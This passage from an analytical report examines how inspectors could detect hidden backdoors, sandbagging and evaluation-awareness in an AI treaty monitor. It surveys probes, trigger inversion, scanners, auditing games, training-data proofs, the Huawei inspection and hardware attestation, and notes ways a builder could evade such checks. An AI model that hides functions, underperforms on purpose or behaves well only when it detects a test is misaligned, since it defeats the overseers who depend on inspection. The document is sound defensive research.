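The loyalty in these models also depended on evidence that the situation was real and that the user was not a researcher probing the model. This is a serious problem for any inspector who relies on behaviour, because if a system can distinguish tests from real use, its hidden function can stay inactive throughout the inspection, however many tests the inspector runs.

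Language models can often tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts as one or the other. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that it would rank a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Newer models are probably better at this. The models in the study were told to look for tests, so the result doesn't show that they do so unprompted or behave differently when they find one.

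Suppose a hidden function would show itself in 10 per cent of well-chosen tests, but the model recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves properly in those. The function would then show itself in only 2 per cent of tests. If the model's chance of recognising each test were independent of the others, the inspector could compensate by running more tests, since 100 of them would still have an 87 per cent chance of finding the function. But an inspector's tests tend to resemble each other, and a model that recognises one may recognise them all. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

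The monitor's inspector could make its tests harder to recognise by mixing doctored images with real ones after the monitor is in service. The inspector could also drive its own launchers under different kinds of roof and see whether the monitor reports them. But a sensible saboteur would limit the blind spot to the weaker state's territory, where the inspector has no launchers to move.

### Inspections of Chinese models

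The American government's tests of Chinese models are perhaps the closest example of a state that leads in AI inspecting the work of one that is behind. In its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI put the American lead at roughly eight months. The Chinese developers had not built these models for the United States, but they had published the weights, so the inspectors could download and test them without the developers' agreement.

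In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. Agents using the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than agents using leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

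These results show that the models were easy to misuse and leaned towards the Party's version of events, but not why. One would expect weak resistance to hijacking from a company that had spent little on security, but it might also suit a state that wanted foreign systems to be vulnerable. The later GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, withstood every publicly available hijacking attack that CAISI tried. That makes a general Chinese policy of leaving models open to hijacking seem less likely, although it doesn't reveal DeepSeek's own reasons.

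The language of a test can change the result. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and only 7 per cent in English. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports a smaller gap for DeepSeek V3.1, which repeated misleading talking points in 12 per cent of Chinese answers and 5 per cent of English ones. An inspector testing only in English would have missed most of this behaviour. Either a deliberate rule or censored Chinese training text could produce the gap. Even a deliberate rule would arguably be a disclosed restriction, since Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

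*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how well Moonshot's newer model could attack computers. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that the model scored 32.2 per cent overall, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. A low score on such a test is not evidence for or against a backdoor.

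The security company CrowdStrike came closer to a test for hidden functionality in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its researchers gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and varied one line of background that should have made no difference, such as whom the code was for. They ran every task five times with each of 121 versions of this line, making 30,250 requests. An AI judge then rated the security of the code. On a sample of 85 programs, it identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy, measured against a human reviewer.

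With no added background, 19 per cent of the programs had serious vulnerabilities. When the researchers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is 43. The researchers generated 250 programs with each version of the background line, so 68 programs had serious vulnerabilities in the Tibet version, compared with about 48 at the ordinary rate. A gap that large would arise by chance in perhaps three comparisons out of a hundred, and the researchers made about 120. The finding is more convincing because the worst results clustered around Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong, which would be unlikely to happen by chance.

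DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases. In some of these, it planned the task in detail in its reasoning before refusing. Because the researchers ran the published weights themselves, they could rule out a filter on DeepSeek's website and conclude that the refusals came from the model.

The tests could not show whether anyone intended the insecure code, or who. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to assess the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code for particular groups. It suggests that training on the Chinese Communist Party's values may have taught the model to associate these groups with bad things, and that this accidentally affected unrelated work. A saboteur trying to weaken Tibetan organisations' software could have produced much the same results, and more tests of the same kind would not distinguish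 sabotage from accident.

After a seven-month investigation with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. Chinese commentators see such warnings as commercially motivated. In *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences describe published security tests as a typical tactic for frightening companies away from Chinese models. CrowdStrike does sell security products, and CAISI announced its DeepSeek results with a statement from the commerce secretary that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A Chinese developer would have some reason to dispute an accusation of sabotage based on a few percentage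 points.

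## Examining the weights and internal activity

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers (reward hacking) and then to conceal this objective. Teams that did not know the objective tried to find it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams succeeded. This is encouraging, but with only four teams, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent.

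CrowdStrike could not tell from behavioural tests whether DeepSeek's insecure code was sabotage or an accident. An inspector with white-box access can also examine how a system arrives at its answers, and doesn't necessarily need a copy of the weights to do so. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes an intermediate arrangement in which the inspector can run any test on the system but can't take the weights away. This might suit a weaker state that is willing to have its monitor examined but not copied.

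### Probes

Each layer of a network turns its input into a new list of numbers, called activations. These are the internal activity that an inspector can record. A probe is a simple classifier that takes one layer's activations and returns a score for some property, such as whether a backdoor is active. To train a probe, the inspector needs examples for which it already knows the answer.

Suppose the stronger state suspects that striped roofs make the treaty monitor overlook launchers. It collects images in which this happens and similar images that the monitor handles normally. A real layer may produce thousands of activations for each image, but two are enough to show the calculation.

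| Image | Backdoor | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| A | active | 3.2, 0.8 |
| B | active | 2.8, 1.2 |
| C | inactive | 0.9, 2.1 |
| D | inactive | 1.1, 1.9 |

The average activations are (3, 1) when the backdoor is active and (1, 2) when it is not. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, −1). To score an image, the inspector multiplies its first activation by 2 and its second by −1, then adds the results. The two averages score 5 and 0, so a reasonable threshold is halfway between them, at 2.5. A new image with activations (2.6, 1.4) scores 5.2 − 1.4 = 3.8, which is above the threshold, so the inspector concludes that the backdoor is active.

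Researchers used this calculation in TrojAI, a programme run by the American intelligence community's research agency to find hidden functions in AI models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes probes on 40 language models with backdoors triggered by fixed phrases. Some of the texts without a trigger contained its last word, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising that word. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the probes averaged 0.935, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and half of them scored above 0.99. The average was as low as 0.865 for backdoors trained in a particular way.

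The researchers needed the triggers to make their training examples, though, and an inspector who already has the trigger can demonstrate the backdoor without a probe. An alternative is to train a probe for something more general, such as deception. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors told a model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, gave it true and false statements, and trained a probe to distinguish the resulting activations.

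A deception probe doesn't require a known trigger, but it will probably have nothing to detect if the backdoor stays inactive throughout the inspection. It might be more useful once the monitor is in service, because it could run alongside the monitor and raise an alarm when the trigger appears.

### Splitting activity into features

A probe answers one question that the inspector chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder can suggest questions the inspector hadn't thought of. It is a separate network that takes in a layer's activations and learns to rebuild them from a long list of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time. If a is the list of activations, the autoencoder finds

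a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, the d's are the patterns and the f's are their strengths, nearly all of which are zero for any one input. The inspector looks at which inputs activate a feature and names it accordingly, for example "snow" or "government regulation".

In Sheshadri and colleagues' study, this helped with a model that had a hidden bias against regulating AI. Their investigating agent found the bias in 1 of 16 audits when it could only talk to the model, and in 8 of 16 when it could also see the active features. Some of those features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to question the model about AI policy. But the agent did better still with tools that only sent inputs and read outputs, finding the bias in 15 of 16 audits.

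The agent also missed some useful clues. Another model had a habit of writing programs that just reproduced the expected answers to known tests. The autoencoder found a closely related feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about coding and failed to identify the habit.

A feature that responds to a trigger may not cause the hidden behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Features distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. But when the researchers switched off features that reliably responded to the trigger, the model usually changed language anyway, and switching them on rarely made it do so.

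The treaty monitor would presumably have features for roofs, including striped ones, even without hidden functionality, because it has to distinguish roofs from launchers. The inspector would still have to show that a particular feature made the monitor miscount.

### Working back to the trigger

An inspector can also start from the behaviour it fears and search for an input that causes it, a method called trigger inversion. For the monitor, software could add a random patch to many images of launchers, use the weights to calculate how changing each pixel in the patch would affect the count, and adjust the patch so that the monitor overlooks more launchers. After many repetitions, the patch may come to resemble the trigger. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, although it needs a lot of computing power.

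A 2024 competition tested how recognisable such reconstructions are. The organisers planted 16 triggers in an image classifier, and 100 people tried to identify the reconstructed triggers from lists of eight options. With one TrojAI team's tool, 92 per cent recognised a clownfish and 85 per cent a fork. Fewer people recognised triggers that gave the whole picture a texture, from 27 per cent for jellybeans down to 5 per cent for wood grain and elephant skin, which is worse than guessing. The tool came second in the competition, and most of the other entries also did badly on textures.

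This suggests that the stronger state might recover a symbol painted on a roof but have more trouble with a trigger that depends on the texture of the whole scene. The state may not need to recognise the pattern, though. If adding an unrecognisable patch reliably caused the monitor to leave launchers out of its count, that would be reason enough to question the builder.

Words are harder to reconstruct because software can't change one word gradually into another. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) trained about 800 language models with backdoors and gave the inspector the weights and a description of the behaviour to worry about. Three methods that used the weights to guide the search never recovered a planted trigger, but they found other strings that made the models misbehave by exploiting general weaknesses.

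A simpler method worked wherever the backdoor was effective. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens, each with around 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the feared behaviour. However, they had added the real trigger to the list, so the experiment shows only that an inspector can recognise a trigger that is already among the candidates. An inspector could probably try every one-token trigger, but not every longer phrase.

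In Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a team at Microsoft avoided much of this search by getting the model to reveal candidates. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model the marker that normally comes before a user's message, but no message, and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different settings, and the model often reproduces training examples that contain the trigger.
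2. It collects fragments that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few simple questions and scores the effect. A trigger tends to make the answer unusually predictable and different from the normal one. Inside the network, the words of the question also draw unusually little on the fragment.
4. It tests the ten best fragments on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

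The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed hostile phrase and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 per cent. If the scanner misses 5 backdoors in 41 and raises no false alarms, a clean report would lower a 10 per cent initial suspicion, as in the earlier example, to about 1.3 per cent.

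The experiment also showed that a backdoor may activate without its full trigger. Parts of the trigger often worked, and in the smallest model a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An inspector can therefore sometimes expose the hidden function by reconstructing only part of the trigger.

But the scanner's last step requires knowing roughly what kind of change to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed phrases and another for insecure code. Both measures might miss a secretly loyal model that chose a different way to help its principal in each conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues also concentrated on triggers with fixed wording. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as any indication that the year is 2028. Even when they knew what the backdoor did, their methods worked on toy examples but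 failed in more realistic settings.

Another weakness is the scanner's reliance on what the model has memorised. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on their own backdoor and found only weak signs that the model had memorised the relevant examples. They propose comparing the suspect model with another one.

### Comparing a model with others

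Haselhorst and colleagues take a publicly available model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then give both models new prompts and add up the differences between their activations across all layers. The training teaches the clean model the suspect's everyday behaviour but not the hidden function, so the two should differ most on prompts related to the trigger. The method ranks the prompts by this difference, and the inspector then has to interpret the ranking.

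One test model responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter by quoting the villain, Voldemort. On prompts that triggered this, the difference was about 204 standard deviations above its average for ordinary prompts. On related prompts that didn't trigger it, the difference was still 3.7 standard deviations above average, so an inspector could perhaps have used these prompts to find the trigger. A political backdoor was harder to spot. It required the user to claim a connection with the federal government and to ask for a policy position. On prompts that met both conditions, the difference was 7 standard deviations above average.

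The test used the same 5,180 prompts for every model. Claude wrote them without knowing there were any backdoors, but the researchers had asked it to include a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some prompts like these. That is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter, but a collection of satellite images may contain nothing like the roof a saboteur has chosen as a trigger.

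The method suits cases where the builder adapted a public base model, because the inspector can download the same base model and compare the two. But if the base model already contained the backdoor, both models would have it, and the comparison could miss it.

TrojAI teams also compared models by their weights, without running them on any inputs. They trained detectors on many clean and tampered models to find statistical patterns that distinguished the two. A detector then takes a new model's weights and returns a probability that the model contains a backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that this method is fast but becomes much less effective as models get larger and more complex.

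To use weight analysis on the treaty monitor, an inspector needs a set of comparable monitors. The stronger state could probably afford to train a few hundred, some with planted backdoors, because counting launchers is a narrow task. But the TrojAI detectors were very sensitive to details such as how long a model had trained, so a detector developed on the stronger state's own monitors might do badly on its rival's.

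The detectors also raised false alarms about clean models that had learned misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. TrojAI calls these shortcuts "natural" trojans. If none of a monitor's training images showed a launcher near a farm, the monitor might learn to ignore launchers there, and it could then look much like a sabotaged monitor.

### Bringing out a concealed ability

An inspector can also train the system further and see what changes. This is useful against sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. Taylor and colleagues studied sandbagging at the UK AI Security Institute in a contest between a red team and a blue team, each with three or four people. The red team prepared five language models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, concealed abilities. Cedar did badly on many tasks unless it received a password, while Oak did badly only on certain hacking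 exercises. The other three were harmless, though some had odd habits, such as switching between languages, meant to confuse the blue team.

The blue team had to say which models were sandbagging. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could train the models. The table shows the probability the team gave that each model was sandbagging. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the figures are probably exaggerated.

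| Model | Concealed an ability? | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team accused all three harmless models and concluded that only Cedar was fit for use. It judged one of the five models correctly in that phase and two in the second. Yew was a copy of the team's comparison model, which the team knew to be harmless, with extra layers added that did nothing. The team found Yew's behaviour suspicious, partly because Yew performed worse than the team expected from a model of its apparent size.

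In the first phase, deception probes gave Cedar raised scores on many tasks, but some of the harmless habits also triggered them, and the team didn't trust them over its other evidence. The team changed its mind after training the model further. For each task, it trained the model repeatedly on one correct answer from a stronger model, then measured performance on the whole test. A model that lacks an ability should learn little from a single example, whereas one that conceals it may recover it quickly. Cedar's test scores rose above the level it had reached with the password.

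The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises. When the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, compared with only 13 when it was given the password. But harmless models sometimes improved too. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on difficult science questions, which helped persuade the team, wrongly, that it was sandbagging. The method was therefore better at recovering hidden abilities than at proving that a model had hidden any. Taylor and colleagues also caution that abilities locked behind a password may be easier to recover than those a model conceals for its own reasons.

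The stronger state could try this by collecting images in which the monitor missed a launcher, training it on one of them, and checking whether it then finds launchers in the others. A large improvement would suggest that the monitor could already recognise them, which would be some evidence of sabotage rather than a shortage of training images. However, a saboteur might have created the blind spot by leaving such images out of the training data, and then there would be no concealed ability to recover. And if the blind spot depends on an unknown trigger, the inspector may have no missed launchers to start from.

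### What access to the weights adds

Sheshadri and colleagues compared white-box and black-box tools, and none of the five white-box tools did as well as the best black-box one. On the easiest models to audit, the white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the strongest training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

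The worst white-box tool added a pattern to the model's activations that was supposed to make it more honest. The agent succeeded in 22.3 per cent of audits with this tool instead of 35.5, because the altered model's answers often included false confessions and the agent spent its time investigating them. One of the best tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It helped the agent find the bias against AI regulation in 14 of 16 audits.

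White-box access may still be useful despite these results. The agent often failed to use good evidence, so a stronger inspector might get more from the same tools. The planted behaviours also appeared in conversation when the agent raised the right subject. But Cedar's answers revealed nothing obvious, and in that case the probes pointed in the right direction when transcripts and prompting did not. Examining internal activity is probably most useful when a system's outputs look normal.

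Having the weights also makes behavioural tests easier. The inspector can run as many copies as it can afford, change any part of the input, and train a copy without affecting the original. A company that offers its model only through a website may allow none of this.

### Whether the results carry over to a real builder

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models in which researchers planted the behaviour. A real builder would choose which function to hide, expect an inspection, and be able to test the model against every published method before handing it over.

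Detectors often do worse on models unlike those used to develop them. Detectors from four TrojAI teams scored perfectly in one official test on language models. Reese and colleagues then tried them on 12 models whose backdoors had been too unreliable to qualify for that test, and the worst result was close to guessing. In a similar trial on models that answered questions about a text, most detectors lost little accuracy. An inspector might not know in advance which result to expect. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two earlier scanners on their own models, and both detected fewer backdoors than originally reported.

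The test models may also be unusually easy to examine. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief training on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activity, while a behaviour that emerged more gradually might be harder to find. In the sandbagging contest, the blue team lost even though the rules prohibited the red team from training its models to evade white-box detectors. Earlier research had shown that such training can work.

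Haselhorst and colleagues simulated a builder who knew their method but not which prompts the inspector would use. The builder could not hide the backdoor from the comparison without weakening the backdoor. This is better evidence than a test on an unsuspecting builder would provide, but they tried only one kind of evasion, and a determined state would try others.

Published detection rates may be a better guide to a monitor built by the weaker state than to one built by the stronger state. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by taking an open base model and training it briefly. Sheshadri and colleagues used only 6,000 example conversations per behaviour for some of their models. A state well behind in AI would probably work in much the same way, perhaps with the same base models, whereas a leading developer could spread a hidden function through months of original training. TrojAI did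 not cover language models with more than about 7 billion weights, but a system for counting launchers could well be smaller than that.

The reply is reasonable, but if a weak builder resembles the researchers who made the test models, it may also be able to do what they did. The red team that defeated the British inspectors had three or four people, and it built both of its sandbagging models from a freely available one. A state could employ many more people and discard every attempt that its own tests detected. On the models that were hardest to audit, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent had an average success rate barely above 20 per cent, the level at which tampering stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example. Its task was also easier than a real inspection.

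The two governments could make the search easier by limiting the size of the monitor. Reese and colleagues found that a builder had more room to hide a backdoor when a network was much larger than a simple task required, and a system that only counts launchers may not need a large base model.

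## Checking the build record and the deployed copy

An inspector who can't find a hidden function in the finished monitor can still look for the point where someone put it in. This requires the build record, which consists of the training data, the code, the settings, the logs and the copies of the weights that the builder saved during training.

A builder that is well behind loses less by opening its build record or its weights than a leading developer would. If the weaker state's laboratory used training methods that the stronger state's engineers gave up three years ago, those engineers will learn little from reading its code. Letting the weaker party build therefore gives the inspector access that a stronger builder would probably refuse.

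The satellite images are still sensitive, but *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a way to check a record without disclosing it. The builder gives the inspector only hashes, short fingerprints that don't reveal the files' contents. The files go to an isolated computer cluster, which runs the inspector's checks. Beforehand, the builder verifies that the cluster can't communicate with the outside world and has no permanent storage. This works only for checks that a computer can do alone, because the inspector's staff never see the images. The two states could reserve it for the most sensitive images and open the rest of the record to the inspector.

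### Reading the data and the code

If the builder taught the monitor a backdoor through doctored examples, those examples should be in the training data. An inspector who has the data can limit the search to patterns that appear in the images.

Suppose the builder used 200,000 labelled images, of which 300 show launchers under striped roofs with the label "no launcher". The stronger state could run its better monitor on all of them and list the images where the monitor's output differs from the label. If the output also differs from the label on 2 per cent of the other images, the list will contain about 4,000 of those and most of the 300 deliberately mislabelled ones. A small team could look through the list in a few days and would probably notice the striped roofs.

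Data review is less useful when the builder has left something out. The inspector can count the launchers shown in each kind of setting and ask why none appear under netting, but the builder may have an innocent explanation. A model can also pick up traits from data in which no reader would see anything wrong.

The inspector would search the code for lines that change labels as the program loads the images, give some examples extra weight, or read a file that is missing from the record. The builder's own training program might be only a few thousand lines long, so a team could read all of it, but the program would rely on much larger public software libraries. The inspector can also compare the logs with the record. If the logs show that the computers ran for 90 hours and the record accounts for only 70, the inspector should ask about the other 20.

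The intermediate copies can show when a behaviour appeared. If the builder saved 20 copies, and the first 14 find nine in ten launchers under striped roofs but the last six find only two in ten, the inspector would examine the images used between the fourteenth and fifteenth copies. But this works only if the inspector already suspects striped roofs.

### Training the monitor again

All of this assumes the record is genuine. A dishonest builder could train on one set of images and hand over another. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust for training data, raises the possibility of a developer training first on a private data set and then on the trust's.

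Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, suggested that both parties could inspect all the data and train the model themselves to confirm they get the same weights. He compared this to several people compiling a program from the same source code and checking that the results match.

Repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same weights, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of the calculations. A computer that kept only three digits would add 0.4 to 100 and get 100, then add another 0.4 and still get 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8 and round that to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run. Each small difference affects the next adjustment of the weights, so two runs drift apart even if nobody has tampered with either. Engineers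 can often prevent this by fixing the order of the calculations, but training then takes longer, and the inspector generally needs the same chips and software.

Over a short stretch of training, the drift is small. An inspector can therefore start from one saved copy, repeat the training up to the next, and measure the error as

distance between the re-run and the reported copy ÷ average distance of the two from the starting copy

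For example, take a network with two weights. The record lists them as (1.00, 2.00) in one copy and (1.30, 2.40) in the next, a distance of 0.50. The inspector's re-run ends at (1.31, 2.39), which is 0.014 from the reported copy, an error of 2.8 per cent. If honest re-runs usually differ by up to 5 per cent, rounding could explain this. If the re-run had ended at (1.40, 2.20), the error would have been 45 per cent, and the inspector would have good reason to think the record for that stretch was false or incomplete.

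Re-running only part of the training saves money but may miss the part where the builder used undisclosed data. Suppose the record divides training into 18 stretches and the builder used such data in nine of them. An inspector who re-runs three stretches at random has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of the nine. If the builder used it in only one stretch, the chance of including that stretch falls to 17 per cent.

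### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, combined re-running with cheaper tests. They call any procedure that lets a builder convince an inspector which data produced a set of weights a proof of training data. Theirs works roughly as follows:

1. Before training, the builder's software computes a hash of the whole data set and uses it to choose the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing a single example would change both completely, which makes it very hard to train a model first and find a different data set to match it afterwards.
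2. The builder trains the model, saves copies at regular intervals, and gives the inspector the data, code, settings and copies.
3. The inspector recomputes the hash and checks the starting weights and the order of the examples.
4. The inspector tests whether each copy has learned the examples that supposedly came just before it.
5. The inspector measures how far the weights moved between copies and looks for unusual jumps.
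6. The inspector re-runs any suspicious stretches and perhaps a few others.

The fourth step relies on a model's tendency to do slightly better on examples it has just been trained on. The inspector subtracts the model's error on an example from its average error on examples kept out of training. If the average is 3.20 and the error on the example is 3.05, the model's advantage is 0.15. In experiments with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, this advantage was on average largest in the copy saved immediately after training on the data, and it faded later. Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern in models with up to a billion weights. An inspector who tests 1 per cent of the examples can do all the new checks with about 1.3 per cent of the original computation, not counting any re-runs.

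Choi and colleagues then simulated several kinds of dishonest builder. Their tests exposed records that joined two training runs together and records with invented intermediate copies. The tests could also detect when a builder had left out as little as 5 per cent of the data it claimed to have used. Undisclosed extra data was harder to detect, because an inspector can't test a model on examples nobody has handed over. But when the researchers added extra data to one stretch of training, re-running that stretch revealed it.

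However, they acknowledge that their method does not catch small additions of data or small changes to the weights, so it cannot yet detect an inserted backdoor. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs, because nobody can list the training data in advance. They tested only language models and expect that the memory test may need adjusting for image models, which often go through a smaller data set many times. The treaty monitor would probably be an image model.

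These limits may matter less for a small monitor. Choi and colleagues wanted tests that needed little computing power, because a government that repeated every developer's training would need as much as all the developers combined. The stronger state has only one monitor to check and could repeat its entire training several times. This would show how much the weights vary between honest runs, so the inspector could accept a smaller discrepancy. If the builder had also fixed the order of the calculations and the inspector had the same chips, the weights should match exactly, and even one undisclosed image would normally produce a mismatch. But if the laboratory started from someone else's base model, it probably couldn't supply the record of how that model was made.

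An exact match would still show only that the record is accurate. If the 300 doctored images are in the record, training on them again will produce the same backdoor. The inspector therefore needs to re-run the training to check whether the record is complete, and read the data to look for anything suspicious.

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that Wiblin was being too optimistic. People have deliberately put vulnerabilities into open-source projects, even though anyone can read the code. Shulman thought even a history of every change to a program and every meeting of its programmers wouldn't necessarily be enough. But he said it "certainly helps", because every extra record is another place where a saboteur might slip up. For example, someone who doctored the labels might also have to forge the labelling company's invoices and the logs of the computers that stored the images. Even a moderate increase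 in the detection rate may deter a saboteur.

### Britain's inspection of Huawei

Britain has tried inspecting a foreign supplier's work on a large scale. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Oxfordshire in November 2010 to examine the Chinese company's equipment for British telecommunications networks. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. An oversight board reported on the centre's work every year from 2014. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

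Huawei was one of the world's largest telecommunications suppliers, not a technically weak builder, so the case illustrates the difficulty of inspection more than the advantage of having a weaker party build. The inspectors were highly capable too. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) calls the centre's researchers world-class, and in 2018 they reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to the network operators.

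The inspectors' main difficulty was showing that the software they examined was the software in use. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. To check that Huawei's source code produced its binary, the inspectors tried to build the binary themselves and compare it with Huawei's. The two could differ as long as the inspectors could explain any differences.

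They first tried this in 2011 and failed. The board's *Annual Report 2020* explains that staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only the source code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it since 2017. Yet the board's *2016 Annual Report* had concluded that any risks to national security from Huawei's involvement in critical networks had been "sufficiently mitigated". By 2018 the board was more cautious. The Independent's *Huawei poses security risk to UK telecoms network, British spies warn* reported the board as saying it could offer "only limited assurance" because the inspectors could not trace the code they had examined to the equipment in use.

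Having the full source code did not solve the problem. The HCSEC Oversight Board found that Huawei's build computers contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some of the tools could produce different binaries from the same code, and some components with the same version number had different contents. The inspectors managed a repeatable build of one broadband product, but no British operator could install it because it depended on software versions that their networks didn't have. By the end of 2019 the inspectors had confirmed a match for eight product builds. They completed 42 product evaluations that year.

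The board also pointed out that a match did not guarantee security. The vulnerabilities were in the genuine code, and anyone who knew about them and could reach the equipment might exploit them. The National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. But a deliberate weakness would have been hard to recognise among so many accidental ones.

In 2010, British officials first demanded that Huawei keep proper track of its code and tools, and inspectors were still finding serious problems in 2018. Relying on a weak builder carries a similar risk, because an inexperienced laboratory may keep poor records even if it has nothing to hide. The two governments should agree on how to keep the record before training begins.

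The products also kept changing. In 2019 the inspectors had to examine five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four operators. After they found critical vulnerabilities in another product, Huawei's repair added a command that switched off other protections. Huawei later fixed the vulnerabilities satisfactorily, according to the board's *Annual Report 2021*, but the overall quality of its software did not improve in 2020.

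That year, the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei, which had already begun replacing American components. The National Cyber Security Centre feared that the new rules would prevent it from giving sufficient assurance about some products, so it advised operators to stop buying them. The inspectors hadn't discovered a backdoor, but they were losing confidence that they could assess what Huawei would supply next.

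### Confirming that the inspected weights are in use

Weights are easier to match than Huawei's binaries, because the inspector examines the same file that the monitor runs. On the day of the inspection, both governments can compute a hash of the file, which is usually a 256-bit number, whatever the file's size. Changing one weight from 0.031 to 0.032 would produce a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. If the deployed file's hash matches, its weights are the ones the inspector examined.

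But the deployed machine has to compute that hash, and a dishonest operator could program it to display the expected number while running other weights. Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this. A chip in the machine contains a secret key that the machine's software can't read. The inspector sends the chip a new random number. The chip hashes the software and weights that the machine has loaded, then uses its key to sign the hash together with the random number. The inspector checks the signature using a public key from the manufacturer. Because the random number is new each time, the operator can't send back an old answer.

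Attestation requires both governments to trust the chip's manufacturer. Shulman observed in 2024 that the United States and its allies led in semiconductors, so a weaker state might have to rely on a chip made by its rival or its rival's allies. The chip's statement may also cover only what the machine loaded at startup. Researchers with physical access to such chips have sometimes extracted their secret keys, which an operator could use to forge the signature.

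The governments could therefore put the machine in a locked cabinet, each attach their own numbered seals, and point cameras at it. Nuclear inspectors similarly use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved material between visits. A seal makes it harder to open the cabinet unnoticed, though it doesn't stop anyone from opening it. If a seal is broken, the governments should stop relying on the machine until the inspector has checked it again.

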